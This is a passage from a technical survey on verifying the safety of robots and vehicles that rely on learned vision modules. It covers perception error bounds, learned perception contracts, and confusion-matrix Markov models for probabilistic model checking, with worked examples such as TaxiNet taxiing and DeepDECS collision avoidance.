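*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) combines system level synthesis with nonlinear planning. It optimises the path and the controller together, so the robot can take a route on which it sees better. A large pretrained vision network, DINOv2, turns each image into features, and a learned projection reduces these to a few numbers. To bound the error, the method fits a polynomial in the state that lies above the errors measured on calibration data, except for outliers, which the fit may exclude with a penalty.

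In one test, a simulated car crossed a car park under an overhead camera, with an almost opaque patch over the middle of the scene. The optimised path went round the patch, while the path from a planner that assumed perfect perception went through it. Across 750 runs, the optimised controller violated a constraint in 1.6 per cent, and the one that assumed perfect perception did so in 6.5 per cent. A simulated quadrotor violated no constraints, and a real wheeled robot completed three runs in an office without leaving its tubes.

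The theorem in *VISION-SLS* rules out violations if its assumptions hold, so the 1.6 per cent violation rate means that some assumption failed, probably the error bound. With 50 calibration points, the bound covered 91.4 per cent of 500 test states. Coverage rose to 99 per cent with 500 points and did not improve further with 1,500. The bound is useful, but it is not a worst-case bound because it still fails at about 1 per cent of test states.

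*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) checks a given controller. It models the state estimate as a function of the observation and an error input from a fixed set, which the user must supply. The analysis searches for the most harmful sequence of errors within a time limit. The estimator may be a neural network, and the dynamics may be nonlinear.

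### Where the bound comes from

A low average error, the usual measure of a network's quality, does not guarantee closed-loop stability. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) gives the example of an unstable system whose perception is perfect inside an interval except at a single point, where the perception module outputs zero. The average error over the interval is zero, but a suitable sequence of target positions leads the system to that point, and the wrong estimate there helps carry it to the edge of the interval. Beyond the edge, the module always outputs zero, so the controller no longer corrects the state, which grows without bound.

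Dean, Chou and their colleagues therefore sample the error at many states and bound the error between samples with a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the error can change from one state to another. If the constant is $L_p$ and every state is within $\rho$ of a sample, the error anywhere is at most the largest sampled error plus $L_p\,\rho$. For their simulated car, Chou and colleagues estimated $L_p$ at 0.024 and $\rho$ at 0.69, so $L_p\,\rho$ is about 0.017.

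But $L_p$ must itself be estimated, and samples alone can't rule out a narrow spike between them. Dean and colleagues add a margin to the steepest slope they observe, but the formula for that margin contains another Lipschitz constant. Chou and colleagues use extreme value theory to extrapolate from the largest sampled values to the true maximum, but the method reaches its stated confidence only in the limit of infinitely many samples. Each estimated constant also adds a chance of failure. If three independent estimates are each valid with probability 95 per cent, the whole guarantee holds with probability about 86 per cent.

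Dense sampling also requires a lot of data. Dean and Recht prove a uniform error bound for a simple type of regression, and their limit on the resulting loss of control performance shrinks like $T^{-1/(p+4)}$, where $T$ is the number of samples and $p$ is the number of quantities to estimate. Halving that limit takes $2^{p+4}$ times as much data, or 64 times as much for a position in the plane. Conformal prediction needs far fewer samples, but its bound holds only with a stated probability.

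Another source is verification. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, object that earlier work on control under measurement errors assumes a bound instead of deriving one. Their camera looks at a flat object of known shape, such as a stop sign or a runway marking. Geometry then determines the ideal black-and-white image for every camera pose, meaning its position and orientation. They train a network on such images and test it on a grid of poses with spacing $\eta$. The certified limit is

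$$\varepsilon = (\eta + \delta)\,(L_{\text{cam}} L_{\text{net}} + 1) + \varepsilon_{\text{grid}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{grid}}$ is the worst error on the grid, $L_{\text{cam}}$ and $L_{\text{net}}$ are Lipschitz constants of the camera model and the network, and $\delta$ allows for different poses that produce identical pixels. Moving from a grid pose to a nearby pose changes the true pose by a small distance and the network's output by at most $L_{\text{cam}} L_{\text{net}}$ times that distance, which explains the factor in brackets. A pose has six coordinates, so halving the grid spacing requires 64 times as many test images.

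In *Perception with Guarantees*, Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026) compute a set of possible poses for each image. They divide the space of poses into boxes and calculate in advance which pixels the object could cover from anywhere in each box. When an image arrives, they discard the boxes that can't have produced it and narrow down the rest. The remaining set is guaranteed to contain the true pose, so the method works like an inverse contract that takes an image as its input.

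Both methods replace statistical assumptions with assumptions about the scene. The object's shape must be known, and the number of wrong pixels must not exceed a set limit. Santa Cruz and colleagues also require the whole object to be visible, and Ladner and colleagues assume that noise never switches off pixels along the object's edges. A branch in front of a stop sign could violate either of the last two conditions. Like other geometric methods, these are not useful for lane detection on an unfamiliar road.

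The remaining option is to choose $\varepsilon$ by hand. Much of the control literature does this, including work on measurement-robust control barrier functions, which restrict commands to those that are safe for every state compatible with the estimate. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) is an early example. A bound chosen this way makes more sense as a requirement than as a claim about a real network, where it has little value. If the scalar system has to stay within 0.6 metres of zero, its gain of 1.2 allows errors of up to 0.5 metres. If the error also grows with distance from zero at a slope of 0.5, only 0.2 metres remain for the constant part. Engineers can then test whether a given module meets that figure.

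### Missed objects

The main objection to these bounds is that some perception errors have no finite size. A detector that misses a pedestrian outputs no position, so no finite $\varepsilon$ can bound its error. Requiring the module to always report some point on a road 10 metres wide limits the error to 10 metres, but the guaranteed radius for the scalar loop is then 12 metres, which is more than the width of the road. The smoothness assumption also fails, since a small camera movement can hide an object completely and make the error jump.

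In one trial where Chou and colleagues let the robot arm leave the trusted domain, the duck left the image and the estimation error rose sharply. Dean and colleagues concede that visual odometry may violate their smoothness assumption when it fails to match features between images. They saw no unsafe behaviour with the robust controller and take this as a sign that no such failures occurred.

Their answer is to keep the system in states where perception works. This works well when the failure depends on the state, as it did with the duck. It does not help against low sun or a lorry that pulls in front of the camera, because the controller cannot influence either. The controller from Leeman and colleagues can steer around a region where the view is poor, but only if that region is known in advance, and they leave total occlusion to future work.

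These models do not include a pedestrian whom the detector misses. In the navigation experiments, the network estimates the robot's position, while the planner receives the obstacles' positions as known inputs. The guarantee of no collision therefore covers only obstacles already on the map. Chou and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of their method and propose estimating the surroundings together with the state.

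Short gaps in the robot's estimate of its own position are easier to handle, because a limit on how long they last can replace the limit on the size of the estimation error. Suppose the scalar system has $\varepsilon = 0.1$ metres, which normally keeps it within 0.12 metres of zero, and the controller does nothing when no estimate arrives. The state then grows by 10 per cent per step. After 16 missing estimates it is at most 0.55 metres from zero, which is within a margin of 0.6 metres, but a 17th missing estimate could take it outside.

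## Learning state-dependent contracts from labelled images

A single error bound must be at least as large as the module's worst error in any state, but no larger than the smallest error that does harm in any state. Often no number meets both conditions. The toy car tolerates errors of up to $1.2 - |x|$ metres in either direction, which limits a single bound to 0.6 metres. Suppose the module errs by up to 0.9 metres within 20 centimetres of the centre, where the car tolerates at least 1 metre, and by up to 0.3 metres elsewhere. None of these errors does harm, but a single bound would have to be at least 0.9 metres. A contract whose set $M(x)$ varies with the true state avoids this conflict because it can allow larger errors in the states where the car tolerates them.

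Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such a contract by hand, even after looking through thousands of images. Algorithms can learn one from images labelled with the true state in which they were taken. The perception module turns each image into an estimate, and the pairs of true value and estimate are the training data. Researchers working with Sayan Mitra at the University of Illinois developed all the methods below and tested them on a few simulated vehicles.

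### A learned centre and a safe radius

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, returned to the lane-keeping car with LaneNet. They again require that the tracking error never grows, an invariant that holds when perception is perfect, and here measure the error by the length of the vector $(d, \psi)$. They then cut the car's states into cells and treat each cell $i$ separately:

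1. Linear regression on the training pairs predicts the estimate from the true value $z^*$. The result, $A_i z^* + b_i$, includes any systematic bias of the module in that cell.
2. An optimisation program searches all states in the cell for the harmful estimate closest to this prediction, where "harmful" means that acting on it breaks the invariant.
3. The radius $r_i$ is slightly less than that smallest distance.

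The contract is then

$$M(x) = \{\, z : \|z - (A_i z^* + b_i)\| \le r_i \,\}.$$

The centre of the set is a piecewise affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant, with different coefficients in each cell. The data determine where the set lies, but its size comes from the safety requirement, so correctness holds by construction. The share of real estimates that fall inside the set, which Hsieh and colleagues call the precision, still has to be measured.

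They measured it on at least 300 simulated images per cell, which showed roads with two, four and six lanes by day and at dawn. If $\hat p$ is the share among $N$ independent images, the true precision $p$ satisfies

$$p \ge \hat p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 300 images and $\delta = 0.1$, the margin is 6.2 percentage points. This holds for one cell at a time. The finest grid had 160 cells, so up to 16 of the bounds could be wrong on average.

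On that grid, several cells reached a precision above 90 per cent. Finer grids did better because a straight line fits the module's behaviour more closely over a small range, and because one difficult state reduces the radius for fewer other states. Precision also rose when the test images showed only two-lane roads.

The paper's conclusion that the whole system is safe in the high-precision cells is too strong. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds, so at 90 per cent precision about one estimate per second lies outside the set, but the proof holds only if all of them lie inside. Some estimates outside the set may still be harmless, because its radius is the distance to the nearest harmful estimate.

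Precision was close to zero in the middle of the lane, where the invariant is so strict that it tolerates almost no error. Where the module is biased, even the centre of the set can be a harmful estimate, which leaves the set empty. When Hsieh and colleagues required only that the length of $(d,\psi)$ stay below 1.27, precision was no longer low in the middle, but it remained low in the corner cells, where the car is off-centre and points further away from the centre. The danger in those cells is real, since Astorga and colleagues report that perception often fails in such states and the controller then steers the car off the road.

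The location of the gap also depends on how the invariant measures the car's deviation. In their 2021 version, Hsieh and colleagues kept LaneNet the same but tried a measure that uses distance alone, and the gap became a strip along the whole lane centre. Engineers therefore can't tell from low precision alone whether to improve the network or choose another invariant.

A second study used a farm robot that drives between two crop rows with the help of an 18-layer network. The robot must stay within 38 centimetres of the middle and 30 degrees of the row's direction, and its network becomes highly inaccurate beyond those limits. The simulated fields contained corn at three stages of growth and tobacco at two. Precision again rose with finer grids and fell near the balanced states and in the corners.

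### Contracts as decision trees

A ball is a crude shape for a contract, because a harmful estimate on one side limits the radius on every side. Astorga and colleagues learn a logical formula instead. They collected 24,144 training pairs for the car and 7,733 for the farm robot. A solver labelled each pair good if the vehicle keeps its invariant when the controller acts on the estimate, and bad otherwise.

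The algorithm then alternates between a learner and a solver. The learner builds a decision tree that classifies every example correctly, using yes-or-no questions about sums and differences of the true and estimated values. The solver searches for a pair that the tree accepts but breaks the invariant. If it finds one, the pair becomes a new bad example and the learner builds another tree. When the solver finds no such pair, the current tree becomes the contract.

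One of the contracts applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre and points slightly towards it. Let $a$ be the distance error in metres and $b$ the heading error in radians. If $a + b < 0.163$, the contract accepts the estimate whenever $b < 0.132$, which is about 7.6 degrees. If the sum is larger, the estimate must meet two further conditions. The first case sets no lower limit on either error. This one-sided tolerance, which a symmetric ball could not express, allows the module to place the car much further left than it is. The controller then steers harder towards the centre, which does no harm within a single step of 0.05 seconds.

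With the relaxed invariant, which lets the deviation grow while it is below a threshold, all training estimates were good in 30 of the car's 40 regions, compared with 22 under the strict invariant. For speeds between 2.5 and 3 metres per second, the algorithm found a contract in all 40 regions. But in the ten regions with bad training estimates, the contract covers only the good estimates, so the module already violates it on some training images. Such a contract can serve as a specification for a better module, but it can't support a safety argument for the existing module.

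Allowing for a range of speeds matters. On one image of a three-lane road, LaneNet detected only two lanes and so misidentified the car's lane. Acting on that estimate preserved the invariant at low speed but broke it at higher speed.

On the 30 good regions, the trees contained nearly all good training estimates, while the balls contained 94.7 per cent on average and 64.2 per cent in the worst region. The trees took about 95 seconds per region to compute, compared with 5 for the balls.

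Astorga and colleagues tested the trees on 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds each and report a "precision" of 99.9 per cent in the good regions. In the ten other regions it was 79.6 or 88.6 per cent, depending on which quantities the tree could use. Unlike Hsieh and colleagues, they use "precision" to mean the share of test pairs that the contract classifies correctly, so rejecting a bad estimate counts as a success. A module could therefore score 100 per cent even if its estimates often violated the contract. Since a correct contract never accepts a bad estimate, the figure measures how seldom the contract rejects a good one.

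The correctness proof also has a small gap. The solver sometimes returned pairs that the contract already excluded, because of rounding and approximated trigonometric functions. When it returned only such pairs, the algorithm accepted the contract, though Astorga and colleagues concede that they did not strictly prove such a contract safe.

### Refinement by data and requirement

Both methods take the range of environments as given. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses an algorithm to narrow that range until a proof succeeds. It also reverses the roles of data and safety by fitting the radius to the data and checking correctness afterwards.

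The user chooses a target conformance, the share of estimates that the contract must contain. Regression gives the centre of the set of allowed estimates as a function of the true state. Quantile regression, which fits a curve that a chosen share of the data lies below, gives the set's radius. A tool then computes the states that the system can reach under all estimates that the contract allows.

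If the reachable set stays within the required region, the algorithm returns the contract and the environments it covers. If the reachable set lies entirely outside the region at some moment, the algorithm reports a counterexample. If only part of the set leaves the region, the algorithm splits the set of starting states, removes some environments, and learns a new contract from those that remain. The removals shrink the range of environments towards one nominal environment.

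The toy car can illustrate one such step, using invented numbers and checking single steps instead of the reachable set. The allowed error is harmless in both directions for every state in the row.

| True distance from centre | Allowed error | Largest error, all conditions | Largest error, without low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 m | 1.0 m | 0.9 m | 0.9 m |
| 0.2 to 0.4 m | 0.8 m | 0.7 m | 0.5 m |
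| 0.4 to 0.6 m | 0.6 m | 0.8 m | 0.3 m |

Only the last row fails. Splitting it at 0.5 metres raises the allowed error for the inner half to 0.7 metres, which is enough if the largest error there is 0.65 metres. The outer half still has an error of 0.8 metres against an allowed 0.6. Further splits can't fix this, because the allowed error is at most 0.7 metres in every state beyond 0.5 metres. Excluding low sun solves the problem, but the proof then no longer covers low sun in any state, including those near the centre where it was harmless.

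Li and colleagues applied the algorithm to two simulated aircraft. The first has six state variables and lands on a runway from 2.3 kilometres away. A network finds key points of the runway in the image, and geometry turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The second is a racing drone with twelve state variables that flies through a series of gates. It estimates its position with a particle filter, which tracks many guesses and keeps those that match the images.

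| | Landing aircraft | Racing drone |
|---|---|---|
| Target conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Training samples required | about 34,500 | 5,756 |
| Refinements | 12 | 23 |
| Conformance on sampled states | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance along simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe flights in the remaining environments | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe flights in other environments | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

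For the landing system, the environments varied in background light and sun angle. The algorithm removed most of the very dim and very bright ones. It also removed a small region of nearly normal background light where glare from the sun hid the runway markings. At the same sun angles, it kept some dimmer environments, where the sun made up for the lack of light. An engineer who set separate limits for brightness and sun angle would probably have missed this pattern. For the drone, the algorithm kept a region around clear air and bright light.

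With a wider range of starting positions, the algorithm reported a counterexample for the landing system, and all 30 simulated flights from the reported states violated the requirement.

The contrast between remaining and removed environments suggests that the algorithm finds conditions that matter, but it is weaker evidence of safety. Along the 30 landings, about 410 of some 30,000 estimates did not conform, or 14 per landing on average, whereas the theorem requires all of them to. One flight left the computed reachable set, though it still landed safely. The radius also does not depend on how far outside it the remaining estimates lie, so a miss of a centimetre counts the same as a miss of a hundred metres. Finally, 30 safe flights are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence).

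### Contracts that guarantee convergence

An aircraft that stays within a safe region may still wander about inside it, whereas a pilot would want it to return to the glide path. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, therefore ask for stability. Their proof uses a Lyapunov function $V$, a measure of deviation that must keep falling until the system reaches a small target region. If $f(x,y)$ is the rate at which the state changes when the estimate is $y$, the contract must satisfy

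$$\nabla V(x) \cdot f(x,y) \le -W(x) \quad \text{for all } y \in M(x),$$

where $W$ is positive outside the target region. The left side is the rate of change of $V$, so every allowed estimate must make the deviation shrink.

A one-dimensional case shows why the target can't be a single point. Let $\dot x = -y$ and $V = x^2/2$, and let the estimate be within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. Then

$$\dot V = -xy \le -|x|\,(|x| - \varepsilon),$$

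which is negative only when $|x| > \varepsilon$. Closer to zero, the estimate may have the wrong sign and push the system away. The contract can guarantee convergence to within $\varepsilon$ of zero but no closer.

The algorithm learns the centre and radius as before. It then divides the states of interest into small cells and uses CROWN, a tool for bounding the outputs of neural networks, to compute an upper bound on the rate of change of $V$ in each cell. If the bound is not negative in some cell outside the target region, the algorithm removes environments and learns a new contract. The check covers only a chosen range of states, so the guarantee applies only to starting points from which a decreasing $V$ keeps the aircraft within that range.

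The test case is again a landing aircraft, and the target region corresponds to a position error of 3.6 metres. The camera supplies only the position, while instruments such as gyroscopes measure the orientation. Li and colleagues found contracts both for simulator images and for Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varied light and amounts of snow. In both cases, the environments in the proof formed an irregular region. Such a region is a candidate for the aircraft's operating design domain, the set of conditions in which its maker declares it fit to operate.

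The Google Earth images bring the method closer to real runways, but the algorithm again aims only for a target share of conforming estimates.

### Choosing, labelling and reusing the data

Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* reported in 2024 that Mitra's team had proved the safety of lane tracking and landing systems. The proofs cover correctness, but conformance rests on test images, which are evidence only about the conditions they show. If a contract is learned from images that vary only in lighting and sun angle, they provide no evidence that it holds on a runway with fresh paint.

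Even within the tested conditions, the conformance rate depends on how the researchers choose the states. In the drone study, it was 72.4 per cent on the training samples and 93.6 per cent along simulated flights. Conformance can also be lower along runs than on samples. For example, a biased module can hold a car at one offset, and if the module does badly there, a good average over all positions means little. Testing therefore needs both samples spread over the whole safe set, because the proof refers to all of it, and recorded runs, because they show which states the vehicle visits most.

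Labels are exact in a simulator but not when they come from GPS, which Hsieh and colleagues suggest for real vehicles. If a contract allows estimates within 20 centimetres of the truth and the labels may be off by 5 centimetres, a measured difference of 18 centimetres could be a true error of 23, so the test should accept only differences up to 15. Timing errors add to the label error. At 10 metres per second, a 50-millisecond delay between camera and GPS shifts the label by half a metre along the direction of travel.

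"Good" and "bad" labels, like those of Astorga and colleagues, also depend on the assumed model of the vehicle. If engineers change the controller or the time step, they have to recompute the labels, even though the images and estimates stay the same.

The greatest statistical risk is testing a contract on the same images used to learn it. A decision tree grown until it classifies every example correctly contains all good training estimates by design, so only its performance on new drives is informative. Those drives contain at least 320,000 pairs, but successive frames are similar, so the number of independent tests is closer to 800, the number of drives.

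The refinement method has a subtler version of this problem. The inequality that links measured and true conformance assumes a contract fixed before the test, but Li, Yang and colleagues apply it to the same samples they used to learn the contract. With 40,000 samples and a simple regression, the resulting error is probably small, but the formula doesn't bound it. Refinement also changes which samples are counted. In one experiment, conformance rose from 85.9 to 89.1 per cent over six refinements while the number of samples fell from 80,000 to 62,638, because the algorithm had dropped the conditions with the largest errors.

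The remedy is to set aside a sample before learning starts and, after the last refinement, test the contract once on the sample's images from the environments that remain. For the margin and confidence chosen in the landing study, about 34,500 fresh images from those environments would be enough. If the contract fails and engineers adjust it, they need a new sample for the next test.

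## Confusion matrices as perception models in probabilistic model checking

If a perception module sometimes violates its contract, engineers can measure how often each error occurs and calculate the chance that the errors lead to an accident. They often have the measurements already, because developers of classifiers routinely count errors in a confusion matrix.

### From counts to a Markov chain

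The analyst first divides positions and headings into classes. Each row of the confusion matrix $C$ belongs to one true state $x$, and the entry $C(x,y)$ counts the test images from that state for which the module reported $y$. Dividing each row by its total gives the estimated chance of each report:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{C(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} C(x,y')}.$$

In the simplest case, the controller $g$ and the dynamics $f$ involve no chance, so the chance of moving from $x$ to $x'$ is the total chance of all reports that lead there:

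$$P(x,x') = \sum_{y\,:\,f(x,g(y)) = x'} p(y \mid x).$$

These probabilities define a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. A model checker such as PRISM or Storm then computes the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. The size of the chain depends on the number of classes, not on the network.

In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) worked out this construction for tasks written in temporal logic, whose formulas describe whole runs with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". They proved that a formula is as likely to hold on the chain as on the original loop of controller and error-prone classifier.

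In their example, a car approaches a spot on the pavement where there may be a pedestrian, some other object, or nothing. The car must stop just before the spot if there is a pedestrian and must not stop otherwise. When a pedestrian is present, the classifier outputs "pedestrian" with probability 10/15, "object" with probability 2/15 and "empty" with probability 3/15.

Suppose the car starts 55 cells from the stopping point at a speed of 10 cells per step. It can lose one unit of speed per step, and since $10+9+\dots+1=55$, it has to brake at every step. Both "pedestrian" and "object" make it slow down, but only "pedestrian" makes it come to a complete stop at the end. The probability of stopping in time is

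$$\left(\tfrac{12}{15}\right)^9 \cdot \tfrac{10}{15} \approx 0.089.$$

(The paper prints 0.895, apparently a misplaced decimal point.) A classifier that is right two times out of three thus stops the car in about one approach out of eleven. The calculation assumes that the classifier's errors are independent from one step to the next. If the classifier repeated its first answer throughout, the car would stop in two approaches out of three.

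Badithela and colleagues also varied the classifier's recall, the share of pedestrians it recognises, and its precision, which falls when it detects pedestrians who are not there. Higher recall with lower precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when there was none, which violates the other requirement. Maximising either measure alone could not satisfy the whole specification.

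### An aircraft on a taxiway

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied the method to an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the plane's distance from the line and its heading. Boeing supplied 11,108 labelled test images. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. The researchers divided these ranges into five position classes, each 3.2 metres wide, and three heading classes, each about 23 degrees wide.

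The heading matrix, with each row divided by its total, is as follows:

| True heading | Images | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

When the plane is on the centre line, TaxiNet reports this correctly in 84.2 per cent of images. It places the plane to the right of the line in 14.8 per cent and to the left in 1 per cent.

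If the reported position is on the line, the controller steers against any reported heading error. If the reported position is right of the line, the controller steers left, or straight if the reported heading is already left. The rules for positions left of the line mirror these.

Two steps are easy to calculate by hand. The plane starts on the line, heading straight, so the right command is to go straight. Three pairs of reports produce that command: centre and straight, right of the line and heading left, or left of the line and heading right. The model treats errors in position and heading as independent, so the probabilities multiply:

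$$0.842 \cdot 0.675 + 0.148 \cdot 0.304 + 0.010 \cdot 0.021 \approx 0.614.$$

The same method gives 0.121 for a left turn and 0.266 for a right turn. Right turns are more common because TaxiNet often mistakes a straight heading for a left one, and the controller then corrects an error that doesn't exist.

After a right turn, the plane is right of the line and heading right. Another right turn would exceed the heading limit. This happens mainly when TaxiNet reports the plane as centred (probability 0.339) and heading left (0.107). A report that the plane is left of the line has the same effect unless TaxiNet recognises the right heading, but its probability is only 0.001. The chance of a heading violation along this path is

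$$0.266 \cdot (0.339 \cdot 0.107 + 0.001 \cdot 0.484) \approx 0.0098.$$

The path that begins with a left turn adds only about 0.000005, because TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in the test images. The total is about 1 per cent within two steps, nearly all of it from misread right headings. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may explain why the network does better on left headings. Developers can also use the calculation to decide which errors to fix first, since overall accuracy (70 per cent for heading) does not distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones.

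The study plots the failure probabilities for longer horizons. PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds with the horizon set to 30. The probabilities fell when the plane used only images that passed a run-time check on the network. Without that check, continuing the calculation from the published tables gives an 8.6 per cent chance of a heading violation and a 7.1 per cent chance of leaving the taxiway within nine steps. About 2.3 per cent of the remaining runs then fail at each step, so the two probabilities reach roughly 25 and 21 per cent after 29 steps.

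No authority would accept an aircraft with these failure rates, but the rates come from a crude model. Its steps have no set duration, and every turn changes the plane's heading by an entire class. The rates are more useful for comparing two networks or two controllers than for predicting how often a real plane would fail.

They also depend on estimated probabilities. The 10.7 per cent rate of right headings reported as left comes from 211 of 1,972 images, so sampling error alone makes it uncertain by about 1.4 percentage points in either direction. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to turn the counts into a confidence interval for the final failure probability. FACT derives a formula for that probability with every uncertain transition probability as an unknown, then searches for the formula's smallest and largest values. Within a two-hour limit, it could not finish with a horizon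 setting above four, and a setting of four allows only three moves in the published code.

Even for that, they had to leave out misreadings that never occurred in the data. In a smaller test, including them barely changed the interval but raised the computing time from 6 to 141 seconds. However, an error that never appears in 2,101 images could still have a true rate of up to 0.14 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). Interval Markov models, which give each transition a range of probabilities, are another way to account for such gaps.

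### Designing a controller around the errors

If the failure probability is too high, engineers can improve the perception module or change the controller. For the first option, Mitra and colleagues describe the tool Pacti, which uses the quotient of contracts. It takes a required probability of success and a contract for the controller, and derives a requirement on the perception module, expressed as a confusion matrix.

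Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, took the second option with a method called DeepDECS. It has three stages:

1. Count the network's errors on test data.
2. Write a Markov chain for the system as if perception were perfect, with the controller's choices left open. A tool then adds the measured errors and makes each choice depend on the network's report instead of the true state.
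3. Search for choices that meet the safety requirements, using a model checker to evaluate each candidate. Keep a candidate only if no other is better on one objective without being worse on another.

The controller can also use the results of checks that run alongside the network, such as whether the network's calibrated confidence is at least 80 per cent. DeepDECS builds separate confusion matrices for predictions that pass and predictions that fail, so that the controller can act more cautiously after one that fails.

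The main example is a robot that travels between waypoints and may meet another moving agent. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the two are on a collision course, and the robot either goes on or waits and looks again. A fuller version of the work, *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (2024), gives the counts for 49,000 simulated cases:

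| True situation | Confidence check | Reported "collision course" | Reported "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | Passed | 2,302 | 180 |
| Collision course | Failed | 2,786 | 353 |
| Clear | Passed | 1,266 | 25,095 |
| Clear | Failed | 8,447 | 8,571 |

When the way was clear, the network was right in 95 per cent of the cases that passed the check and in 50 per cent of those that failed it.

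The paper assumes that another agent is nearby 80 per cent of the time, and on a collision course in a quarter of those cases. When no agent is nearby, the robot always goes on. If the situation is drawn again after each wait, the counts give the following results for three simple rules.

| Rule when another agent is nearby | Chance of no collision | Average number of waits |
|---|---|---|
| Never wait | 80% | 0 |
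| Wait if the network reports a collision course | 97.2% | 0.46 |
| Go on only after a "clear" report that passed the check | 98.8% | 0.81 |

Calinescu and colleagues require a chance of at least 90 per cent, which rules out the first. Choosing between the other two means weighing safety against delay.

In their results, controllers that used the checks came closer to the performance possible with perfect perception. Controllers designed for comparison as if the network were always right did not perform as predicted. In a second application, where a car alerts an inattentive driver, none of these comparison controllers met the limits on risk and nuisance.

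Calinescu and colleagues prove that an additional check never makes the best available controller worse, since the controller can ignore it. The theorem assumes that the error probabilities are known, but in practice they are estimated from test data. Each additional check splits these data further, into up to $2^n$ groups for $n$ checks. Smaller groups give noisier estimates, and a controller tuned to them could do worse in operation than a simpler one. The reported comparisons would not reveal this, because they evaluate the controllers with the same kind of model, and the same estimated probabilities, used to produce them.

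A new network also needs a new confusion matrix. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS so that the running system measures an updated network's errors and computes a new controller.

### A separate matrix for each condition

A confusion matrix averages over all the conditions in the test set. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and found that the network recognised the heading in 91 per cent of the bright images but only 54 per cent of the dark ones. When the plane was centred and heading straight in the dark, TaxiNet output a left heading 621 times and the correct state 499 times.

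They therefore built one Markov chain for each condition, with a joint matrix for position and heading that drops the assumption of independent errors. A scenario consists of a condition and a number of steps. For each scenario, the method computes a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$. The entries of $A$ are the probabilities of starting in one safe state and ending in another, and those of $b$ are the probabilities of failing from each starting state. Two scenarios in a row fail with probabilities

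$$b_1 + A_1 b_2,$$

because a run either fails in the first scenario or survives it and fails in the second. After computing $A$ and $b$ once for each scenario, the analyst can combine them into sequences of any length at little cost.

The aircraft results cover two 20-step scenarios. They give the highest failure probability over all starting distributions in which the plane has at least a 90 per cent chance of being centred and straight.

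| Lighting | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One matrix for all images | 30.7% |

The single matrix models an airport where the light changes at random at every step, so its figure is ten times too high for daylight and far too low for darkness.

The figure of 30.7 per cent is also hard to reconcile with the earlier taxiing study, whose tables imply a failure probability of nearly 60 per cent over 40 steps if both kinds of violation count. The joint matrix may account for the difference, or Watson and colleagues may have changed something else in the model. Either way, the result depends heavily on modelling choices unrelated to the network.

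Their second example is a simulated model racing car that estimates its position from laser scans. In each scenario, the car must complete a segment of track within 30 steps without hitting a wall. From a good starting position, the probability of failure is 6.9 per cent over four right turns, 33.8 per cent over four left turns, and 51.4 per cent over a right turn, two straights and a left turn. In the last scenario, the right turn probably leaves the car badly placed for the left turn, since starting on the right side of the track raises the failure probability for four left turns to 80.4 per cent. Testing each turn separately from a good starting position would not have revealed this.

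Often nobody knows the order of conditions in advance. For such cases, Watson and colleagues look for a condition on the probabilities of the states that works like an invariant. If the condition holds before a scenario, the scenario fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and the condition holds again for the runs that survive. If this is true of every scenario, then any sequence of $k$ scenarios fails with probability at most

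$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

For the aircraft in any mixture of bright and dark periods, $\varepsilon$ is 0.306, which gives a bound of 84 per cent after only five periods. For the racing car on tracks without left turns, $\varepsilon$ is 0.13, so the bound for four segments is 43 per cent, whereas the exact calculation for a right turn, two straights and another right turn gives 6 per cent from a good start. The rule is valid but often too loose to be useful, except on straight track, where $\varepsilon$ is zero and so the bound is zero for any length.

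That zero comes from tests with 1,000 simulated scans per state, all taken near the middle of the state's grid cell. The model also assumes that the controller always knows which type of segment the car is on. Watson and colleagues advise against taking the calculated probabilities too literally.

### Representative images and coarse classes

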